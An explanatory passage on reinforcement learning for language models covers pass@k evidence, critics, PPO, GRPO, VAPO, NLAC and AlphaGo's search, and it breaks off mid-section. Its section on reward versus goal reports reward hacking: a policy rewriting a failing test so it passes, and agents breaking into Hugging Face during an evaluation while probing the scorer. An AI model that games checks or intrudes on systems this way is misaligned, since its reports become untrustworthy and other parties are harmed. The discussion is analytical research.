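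Training on Frozen Lake raised the model's average score over eight runs from −0.16 to 0.57. A much larger related model, with 72 billion parameters and no training on the game, scored 0.38, even though it could write about twenty times as much text before each move.

Results on Snake were much less reliable. The average score rose from −2.61 to −1.49, no better than the large model's −1.26, while the best of the eight runs reached 0.45. A small network that learned action values for Snake alone scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the language models explored too little and that giving every move the same credit made it harder to learn which moves helped.

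The training also produced a fairly narrow skill. Practice on Frozen Lake barely changed the average Snake score, from −2.70 to −2.67, but it helped on a slippery version of Frozen Lake, where the player often slides in an unintended direction.

### New abilities or better selection

A model's score may rise after reinforcement learning because it has learned to do something new or because it more often does what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models' results on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning.

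The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models they had started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on.

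A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

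Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a guess would rarely pass every unit test.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. As part of their evidence, they report that a trained model's answers had low perplexity under a base model. However, they used answers to only two problems, and a long answer can have low perplexity per token and still be very unlikely as a whole. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved the trained model's results at every number of attempts.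 This difference from reinforcement learning makes sense, since distillation adds solutions from another model, while reinforcement learning uses only the model's own.

The KL formula seems to support the same conclusion. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that training from human feedback can't create a line of reasoning to which the base model gives zero probability, because the solution only multiplies each old probability by some factor. But language models normally give every token a nonzero probability. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.04, the factor is e^25, so the formula would raise the probability of an answer from one in ten billion to 88%.

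In practice, the obstacle is finding such an answer. If the base model read the log once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 runs would usually contain no example. The expected gradient would be about 1,600 times smaller than the 0.0448 calculated above.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Success on easier problems can therefore change what the model tries on harder ones. In this way, reinforcement learning can build combinations that the base model would almost never produce.

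*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this by comparing models given up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had learned the component skills, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of it even with many attempts. When the starting model had instead memorised examples of the combined task, it matched the trained model after 32 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), an overview of the dispute, concludes that reweighting alone can't explain all of the gains. It also reports work by Qin and colleagues, who separated mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and checking. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made execution more reliable on problems the model could already approach, and that weak planning limited the model on newer ones.

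Other researchers have reported larger expansions in what models can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a method called ProRL produced such an expansion on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself reports a 100% pass rate on one family of synthetic problems after training in stages. It uses synthetic problems because large mixed collections make it hard to tell what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but success on one artificial family may not carry over to ordinary work.

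*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's in three model families. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplies outside information, as in distillation, this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning alone.

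*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates out a third possibility, that the trained model finishes its answer within the token limit more often. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model completes eight answers to a problem and gets all of them wrong. This test is generous, because a base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts would still fail all eight about two times in three. Even so, the paper's subtitle, "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach", suggests that few gains met it.

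If reinforcement learning mostly selects, it may need to change only a few choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version. The base model wrote the text, but the program used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token, which happened at about 4% of positions.

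| Method on 120 competition problems | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice there | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. A few tokens can have a large effect because each one changes everything after it. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the mixture kept some of the variety that training had removed.

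The failing test has the same structure. The base model can already write both commands, but training needs to change whether the system reads the log and which line it edits. Making the base model more confident in its existing preferences wouldn't help. For example, raising its first-choice probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them would cut the probability of reading the log from 0.2 to 0.004. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that sharpens the probabilities of whole answers in this way and found no consistent gain on the competition problems. So "selection" in this dispute has to include making some unlikely choices the usual ones, as well as choosing what the base model already favours.

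Almost all of this evidence comes from models that write answers without interacting with an environment. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction might produce experience that the base model lacks. *KARL* (2026) provides some evidence from agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its model's average score on one attempt matched the starting model's score on the best of eight attempts. The starting model was GLM 4.5 Air. The trained model's best of two attempts also beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

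*KARL* presents this as proof that training went beyond the starting model's abilities. The result shows a large gain on tasks closer to an agent's work, but sixteen attempts is a small number for testing that claim. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the starting model often overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

For a system that acts, better performance on a single attempt matters even if it reflects no new ability. Given ten separate attempts at the failing test, the base model would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but someone would have to restore the repository after each attempt and recognise the one that worked. Unit tests make it easy to recognise a success, but a system that sends an email or deletes a customer's file may not get a second attempt. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning often makes existing skills reliable and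 sometimes combines them in new ways. There is much weaker evidence that it creates the component skills without a teacher.

### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

A system that has learned from reward need not be trying to get it, as AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues. In policy gradient methods, the return scales the update to the model's parameters. The model usually doesn't receive the return as an input, and the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In the failing test example, that computation could be a habit of opening the log whenever a test fails, with no representation of reward anywhere in the network. Researchers in the field conventionally call any trained policy an agent, so the name isn't evidence that the system has a goal.

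Next-token training scores the model at every position, which leaves little room for longer-term aims. In reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives after fifty steps doesn't show the model how to reach it, so a general ability to pursue intermediate goals may be more useful to the policy and more likely to emerge. This makes it more plausible that a system trained with reinforcement learning has goals of some kind, but it doesn't imply that reward is the goal.

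Behaviour during training often can't show what a policy aims for, or whether it has an aim at all. A policy with a habit of reading logs, one that aims to repair the program and one that aims to maximise its score would all read the log and edit the named line. If the system could also rewrite the test so that it always passes, the first would carry on as before, the second would leave the test alone, and the third would rewrite it.

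If the model can rewrite the test during training, reinforcement learning will favour doing so. Suppose the base model rewrites the test in 1 of 100 runs, edits immediately in 79 and reads the log in 20. Rewriting always earns a reward of 1, which gives it the largest advantage of the three. At β = 0.1, the KL formula would raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.73. But the resulting policy might again have only a habit, this time of rewriting tests, so exploiting a scorer does not by itself show that a system has the score as its goal.

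DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning exploits their errors, a problem called reward hacking. In the last stage of training R1, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to the same problem. This shows that training finds weaknesses in a scorer, but it doesn't show what the trained model represents.

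Dilkes and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to separating habit from reward-seeking. They gave the Snake players a version of the game in which each apple took away 1 point, and the prompt described the apples as poisoned. A player that sought reward and understood the prompt would have avoided them. The best player from ordinary Snake did considerably worse than the model had before training, apparently because it kept seeking apples. This fits Turner's argument and Kenton and colleagues' view that the training process responds to changed effects while the finished policy may not. However, the test used one small model, and the average change over all eight training runs was too small and variable to mean much.

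Some behaviour of more capable systems is harder to describe as a fixed habit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. Investigating an unfamiliar scorer takes more than repeating an action that once earned reward, so the attack is evidence that a trained system can direct its actions at the scoring process. It doesn't establish that a high score was the final aim, since learning how a task is scored can also help a system complete it. A clearer test would give a system full knowledge of the scorer and a task in which doing the work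 properly lowers the score.

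## What a value function adds during training

Reinforcement learning can change a language model's behaviour using only a score for each finished run, which is how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. But a single final score doesn't show which actions led to it, and an agent's run may contain dozens of commands. A critic, which is a learned value function, can score each action separately.

### Credit for each action in a failed run

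Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for a result among the actions that led to it. Suppose the system in the failing-test example reads the log, edits the wrong place and fails. Its return is 0, while the base model's average return is 0.356. A training method that compares the whole run with this average gives both actions a score of −0.356. The update correctly makes the system less likely to edit the wrong place, but also less likely to read the log, even though reading it is the better first move.

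With accurate values for each state, training can score the two actions separately. Each action's credit is the reward plus the value of the state it led to, minus the value of the state before it.

| Action | Value before | Reward plus value after | Credit from a critic | Credit from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0.356 | 0.58 | +0.224 | −0.356 |
| Edit elsewhere | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.356 |

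The critic's two credits add up to −0.356, the difference between the run's return and the average. The value of 0.58 cancels because it is added in one credit and subtracted in the other.

Editing elsewhere has an exact advantage of −0.48, which is the average credit over many runs. This edit's credit is lower, at −0.58, because it failed, while one in ten such edits passes.

Whole-run scores also average to the correct advantage. Of the runs that start with reading the log, 58% succeed and score +0.644, and 42% fail and score −0.356, for an average of +0.224. But the standard deviation of these scores is 0.49, more than twice the average. Reducing the standard error to half the advantage would take about 20 runs that start with reading the log, or about 100 runs in total. An accurate critic assigns +0.224 to reading the log every time, starting with the first run.

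The noise is worse when few actions matter. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how each step in a model's mathematical solutions changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Most steps changed it little or not at all, so scoring one of those steps by the result of the whole run gives a score that is almost all noise.

### Temporal-difference learning

A critic has to learn its values from experience. The simplest method, called Monte Carlo, waits for the run to end and moves the estimate for each state towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate after every action. It compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

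δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + ηδₜ

Here δ is the TD error and η is a small step size. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a critic estimates the value of the start at 0.30, which is too low, and the value of having read the log at 0.58, which is correct. When the system opens the log, the TD error is 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28. With η = 0.1, the estimate for the start rises to 0.328, closer to the true 0.356, before the test is run. If the run then failed, a Monte Carlo update would have lowered the estimate from 0.30 to 0.27.

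Bootstrapping also passes the critic's errors into the credit that actions receive. If the critic wrongly put the value of having read the log at 0.10, reading it would receive a credit of 0.10 − 0.356 = −0.256. Collecting more runs wouldn't help unless the critic's estimate improved. This kind of systematic error is called bias, while the scatter from one run to the next is called variance.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two approaches by adding up the TD errors with decreasing weights:

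Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much an action's credit depends on what happened later in the run. In the failed run, the credit for reading the log is 0.224 − 0.58λ, which is +0.224 at λ = 0, −0.066 at λ = 0.5 and −0.356 at λ = 1. With the faulty critic, the two TD errors are −0.256 and −0.10, and at λ = 1 they add up to the same −0.356. Setting λ to 1 removes the bias from a wrong intermediate value, but it brings back the noise of whole-run returns.

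### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, trains a critic alongside the policy. In the notation of Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, it maximises

E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

where ρₜ is the new policy's probability for an action divided by the old policy's, and Âₜ usually comes from GAE. The clipping limits how far one batch of runs can move the policy. For language models the action is usually a token, but *TSR* (2026) writes the same objective for whole turns, which fits the failing test. With ε = 0.2, a batch that favours reading the log gives no further push once its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24. Meanwhile, the critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the returns.

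Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero, keeps the clipped objective but compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. The advantage of attempt i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every action in the attempt receives this number. If three of eight attempts at the failing test pass, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each action in a passing attempt gets +1.29 and each action in a failing attempt gets −0.77. Some versions, such as the one in *RSPO* (2026), also subtract a KL penalty from the objective.

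The group's mean estimates the value of only the starting state. PPO's critic also estimates the value of later states, such as the state after the agent has read the log.

| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Credit within a run | Can differ for each action | The same for every action |
| Attempts per task | One is enough | At least two, often 8 or 16 |
| Extra computation | Running and training a second network | More attempts at each task |
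| Bias | Errors in the critic, if λ is below 1 | None from a critic, though dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts |
| Variance | Lower, if the critic is accurate | Higher, especially in long runs |

The second network, the critic, takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its training data structures at 112 gigabytes, which doubles PPO's total memory use. *RC-GRPO* (2026) likewise estimates that removing the critic cuts memory use by about half.

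GRPO wastes a group of attempts when they all have the same result, because every advantage is then zero. This would happen in about 3% of groups of eight attempts at the failing test, and in about two-thirds of such groups on a harder task with a 5% success rate.

Methods without a critic can also give credit to single steps. *TRCA* (2026) describes GiGPO, which compares the steps that different runs took from the same state. In the failing-test example, it could compare the runs that had opened the log and give more credit to editing the named line if the runs that did so did better. This requires states to recur, which is less likely in long runs where every attempt goes a different way.

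Models trained with GRPO, which works without a learned critic, can act competently. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns per task. With the largest batches of runs, GRPO came within 0.6 points of PPO, which uses a critic. Agency therefore doesn't require a learned critic, even if it is defined to require training on outcomes. The main argument for using a critic is that it makes training more efficient. PPO's critic is not part of the policy it helps train, so a developer can discard it once training ends.

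### Sutskever's case for value functions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made that case on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He described a system that works on a mathematics or programming problem for a thousand steps and then concludes that its approach is unpromising. With a value function, training can penalise the decision to take that approach as soon as the system reaches this conclusion, without waiting for a final answer. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

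Patel objected that the value of a half-finished task may be too hard to learn. He cited DeepSeek's paper on R1 and pointed out that a programmer may follow a wrong idea and then go back and change it. Sutskever agreed that it might be difficult but expected deep learning to be capable of it. He also said that a system can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

The failing-test example shows two reasons for the difficulty. First, if the system could make several edits and usually noticed and undid a wrong one, that edit would do little harm, so a critic would have to predict the repair as well as recognise the mistake. Second, the correct value changes during training. Once the system always edits the named line, the value of having read the log rises from 0.58 to 0.90, and the critic's old estimate is out of date.

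### Inaccurate critics

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critics often estimated value poorly. They tested models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. To get a reference value for each reasoning step, they had the model continue from that point 256 times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

For the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder problems, the share of critic estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65%. The critic did worse at choosing the best of five possible next steps, staying near chance (one in five) for most of the training. Its errors were also larger late in a solution than early. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

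A standard check had not revealed the problem. The critics' explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that their estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic could score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, without being able to rank the next steps on a single problem, which is the ability that matters for training.

Explained variance is also hard to compare between methods. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a new method's critic had higher explained variance than PPO's late in training, although both learned from final returns. But each critic was scored on its own policy's runs, and one policy's results may have been easier to predict.

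Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. Their method, VinePPO, returns to each intermediate step, generates nine continuations and uses their average result as the step's value. These estimates have no systematic error, but they are noisy. In the failing test example, with nine continuations from the start and nine from the opened log, the estimated advantage of reading the log would have a standard error of 0.23, about the size of the advantage itself. That is still less than half the noise of a single whole-run score.

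VinePPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO on both sets of problems. Its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO needed far fewer of them. It reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster for the smaller model and 1.51 times faster for the larger one. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment speeds up learning.

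When the state is only text, a program can easily return to an earlier point by feeding the model the same text again. Going back is harder or impossible when actions change files or send messages, so a learned critic is more clearly useful in those cases.

### Repaired critics

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance argued in *VAPO* that developers could fix the critic instead of removing it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024. With ordinary PPO, the model scored only 5 out of 100 because its answers became very short and it stopped reasoning.

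They identified two causes. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones lower scores, so the critic starts with wrong estimates for most of the text. The usual setting of λ = 0.95 also means that the final reward has almost no effect on early tokens in long answers. Its weight 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so almost all the credit for those tokens comes from the critic's faulty estimates.

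VAPO makes three changes to how it estimates values and advantages:

- Before the policy starts to learn, the critic trains on complete runs from a fixed policy.
- The critic always learns from full returns (λ = 1), while the policy uses a lower λ.
- The policy's λ depends on the length of the answer, l, through λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l). It is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000.

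Four other changes affect the policy's training rather than the critic. One adds an imitation loss on the model's own correct answers. *VAPO* reports the effect of removing each change separately.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pre-training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
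| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The score for *DAPO* (2025) comes from the same base model. VAPO matched that score with 60% of the training steps, which fits Sutskever's claim about efficiency. Three repeated VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The table also shows that a badly trained critic can be much worse than none. But VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the critic's contribution, since the imitation loss alone added about six points. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.

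### Batch size and task length

Whether a critic helps depends partly on how many rollouts go into each update. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods had the same policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

A larger batch averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. Wei and colleagues measure how well an update's direction agrees with the true policy gradient, using a cosine that equals 1 for perfect agreement:

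expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of runs in the batch. The noise scale, ν, measures how much the estimates vary, and c is the agreement that remains when the batch is large enough to eliminate the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 100 runs per batch, PPO's cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 runs, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.91. The two cosines are equal at about 2,200 runs per batch.

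Longer tasks need larger batches. When a run ends in a single reward between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 for runs of 5 actions to 4,032 for runs of 200.

The training results mostly followed this pattern.

| Task | Small batches | Largest batches |
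|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3-billion-parameter model | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 runs | GRPO ahead or level with 1,024 and 4,096 runs |
| Terminal commands, 4-billion-parameter model | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 runs | Level with 2,048 runs |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO ahead | PPO still ahead with 65,536 runs, if it bootstraps lightly |

Among the terminal agents, PPO with 128 runs per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 runs per batch, GRPO matched PPO in 18% to 29% less computing time. These figures support Sutskever's view that a critic speeds up learning, but only when runs are scarce or expensive. In HalfCheetah, still larger batches might have let GRPO catch up with PPO, as his other claim implies, but the experiment didn't test them.

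The amount of bootstrapping also mattered. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic's intermediate estimates, but only caught up with the versions that relied on them less. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 performed almost identically to the version with the lightest bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the critic only provides a baseline for each state. Much of its benefit in the control tasks therefore came from comparing each return with a better average.

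These critics received information that the policy didn't have and that developers can't always provide. The critics for mathematics received the reference answer and a solution, and those for terminal tasks received the hidden tests and the target state. A critic without this information might help less. Wei and colleagues also trained each version of the terminal agent only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

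### Critics that write explanations

A critic that outputs a single number can lower the probability of a bad action without indicating what would have been better. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, trained a critic that writes text instead. Their method, NLAC, which they first released in December 2025, has four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The critic predicts, in a short summary, how the rest of the run would go, and explains whether the action is a good one.
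3. The model uses the explanation to revise the action.
4. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the revised action at the start.

The same language model does all of this with different prompts. The critic learns to predict through a version of temporal-difference learning. After an action, the model combines what happened next and its prediction of what will follow into a summary, and the critic learns to produce that summary from the earlier state.

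In one customer-service run, a user asked for "a couple of exchanges", and the policy was about to process the first, but the shop's rules allowed only one change to an order. The critic predicted that the second exchange would fail, and the revised action was to ask the user whether anything else needed changing. An ordinary critic could have given the original action a low value, but the policy would have had to find the better one by trial and error.

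Hong and colleagues tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, the game Twenty Questions and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The models trained on τ-bench's shop tasks but not on its airline tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Twenty Questions | Shop tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
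| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| 7 billion parameters, NLAC | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| 32 billion parameters, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| 32 billion parameters, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| 32 billion parameters, NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

PPO, which trains a numerical critic, and GRPO, which doesn't, score similarly throughout, so the critic made little difference here. NLAC's largest gains are on multi-step tasks. With the larger model, NLAC leads PPO on τ-bench by only 2 to 4 points on test sets of 500 scenarios each, which is weak evidence of a difference.

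NLAC's critic predicts results, as a value function does, but it also suggests how to improve the action. Two further experiments help separate these contributions. With the full method, the smaller model's success rate on Twenty Questions was 26.0%. It fell to 12.4% when the model revised its actions using past runs instead of the learned critic, but only to 24.2% when the critic chose the best of four proposed actions, with no revision. On the shop's customer-service tasks, however, choosing among four actions gave 29%, compared with 42% with revision. Predicting results seems to account for most of the gain in Twenty Questions, while the customer-service tasks also depended on revising the action.

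### Advantages as an input to a robot policy

Runs are especially slow for robots, which have to carry them out in real time. The company Physical Intelligence used a value function to improve a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and written instructions. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, which take several minutes and many separate movements.

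The value function predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and it assigns failure a very low value. It learns from the full returns of finished runs. Amin and colleagues chose this Monte Carlo method over temporal-difference learning because it was simple and reliable, although they thought a more sophisticated estimator could do better.

They then label each recorded action by whether its estimated advantage is above a threshold for the task. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input. When the robot is operating, the label is set to positive, and the value function doesn't need to run.

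This resembles conditioning on success, as in Decision Transformer, but the label applies to a single action instead of the whole run. In the failing-test example, with a threshold of zero and labels based on the critic's credits, every decision to read the log is labeled positive, even in runs that fail later. Immediate edits are labeled positive only when they happen to pass. The probability of reading the log therefore rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.45, and the overall success rate to about 55%, compared with 0.33 and 48% for conditioning on success. Lucky edits still count as good decisions. With exact advantages instead of single-run estimates, the model would always read the log and edit the named line, and would succeed 90% of the time.

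Training the real robot on its own experience more than doubled its successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. These results don't isolate the value function's effect, because the data also included corrections by human operators, which the method always labelled positive.

Two smaller experiments used no corrections during the robot's runs. On T-shirts and shorts, the number of successful folds per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 runs each. On a stricter task, where the collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 runs produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. The robot could therefore improve from scored experience alone, though neither experiment included a version without a value function.

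Amin and colleagues also compared three ways of training a policy on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. The policy with the advantage label completed far more folds per hour than the policies trained with PPO or with a method that gives more weight to actions with higher advantages. All three methods relied on advantage estimates, so the difference came from how training used them.

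## What a value function adds when an action is chosen

Developers usually discard PPO's critic once training ends, because the policy can act without it. A system can instead keep a value function and use it to compare actions before taking one, which can improve its choices without changing the policy's parameters. How much this helps depends on where the candidate actions come from and whether the system can predict what each one leads to.

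### Four ways to choose an action

A system that chooses actions by sampling from its policy doesn't need a value function. The base model in the failing-test example chooses this way. It reads the log first in 20% of runs and succeeds in 35.6% of runs.

A system can instead sample several candidates, score each with the value function and take the best. With four samples, the probability that at least one of them is "read the log" is

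1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

and the success rate becomes

0.59 × 0.58 + 0.41 × 0.30 = 0.47

If the system also ranks four samples after reading the log, it finds the right edit 97% of the time and succeeds in 64% of runs overall.

A value function can only rank the actions that the policy proposes. The system would need 14 samples to have a 95% chance that at least one includes reading the log. If the base model read the log once in 10,000 runs, the system would need about 30,000 samples for the same chance, however accurate the value function was.

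Another way to choose an action is to score every available one and take the one with the highest Q, however probable it is under the policy. At the start this always selects the log, which gives a success rate of 58%. If the system also chooses its edit this way, it always edits the named line and succeeds in 90% of runs. A program can score every legal move in a chess position, because there are about 30. It can't score every string that a language model could write as a command, so ranking samples is more practical for language models.

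Search also considers what could happen after the first action. The system uses a transition model to predict the state each action leads to, considers the actions available there, and values the first action by the best result that can follow. In the original example, this selects the same actions as choosing the highest Q. The two methods differ if an immediate edit passes 70% of the time instead of 30%. The base model's Q for reading the log is still 0.58, because after reading it the base model edits the wrong place four times in ten. A system that takes the highest Q would edit at once and succeed in 70% of runs. A system that searches two steps ahead takes the better of the two later edits, so it gives reading the log a value of 0.90 and chooses that first.

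Search can make up for a value function that is inaccurate or describes a poor policy. A system with the optimal values, Q∗, wouldn't need search. But search requires a transition model, which in this case must predict the effect of reading a log the system hasn't read. The model only needs to predict that the log probably contains a line number, not which one.

| Way of choosing | What it needs | Success if used for the first choice only | Success if used for both choices |
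|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the policy | A policy | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Rank four samples | A policy and a value function | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Take the highest Q | A value for every available action | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Search two steps ahead | A transition model, and rewards or values for the states it reaches | 0.58 | 0.90 |

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, used a policy, a value function and search, and its developers measured what each contributed. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can follow every line of play to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe three main networks:

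- The human-move network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. Its best version predicted the right move 57.0% of the time.
- The RL network started as a copy of the human-move network. It then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned by policy gradient.
- The value network learned to predict the winner from a given position when the RL network plays both sides.

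The human-move network is the closest of the three to a bare generative model, since it only learned what people tend to play. The RL network beat it in more than 80% of games when neither used search. The two networks have the same structure, so the difference in strength comes from training.

The RL network also won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Silver and colleagues compare this with 11% for the best earlier network trained only on human moves. But AlphaGo's own network trained on human moves won 55% against Pachi in a separate tournament. Although Pachi's settings differed between the two tests, 55% is a better baseline than 11% for judging what reinforcement learning added.

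The developers first trained the value network on complete human games, and it memorised their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same final result, so the training data contained many near-copies with the same answer. The developers then generated 30 million games and used one position from each, which resulted in errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. One evaluation by this network was almost as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out from the position by the RL network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

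### AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus until reaching a position that the tree doesn't yet cover.
2. Use the human-move network to give each legal move there a probability, P.
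3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, which is a quick game played to the end by a simpler policy.
4. Update the average value, Q, and the visit count, N, of every move on the path.

The bonus for a move is

c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

where c is a constant. The bonus favours moves that people would play and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

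In the failing test example, suppose that c is 1, that each evaluation returns the exact value of the action (0.30 for the immediate edit and 0.58 for reading the log), and that an untried action counts as 0. The first eight simulations would all go to the edit, because the base model gives it a much higher probability. The ninth would try reading the log. After 100 simulations, reading would have 75 visits and editing 25, so the system would read the log. The search starts with the actions that are most probable under the policy, then shifts most of its visits to those with higher values.

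Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and had the resulting versions play each other. The table gives their Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning.

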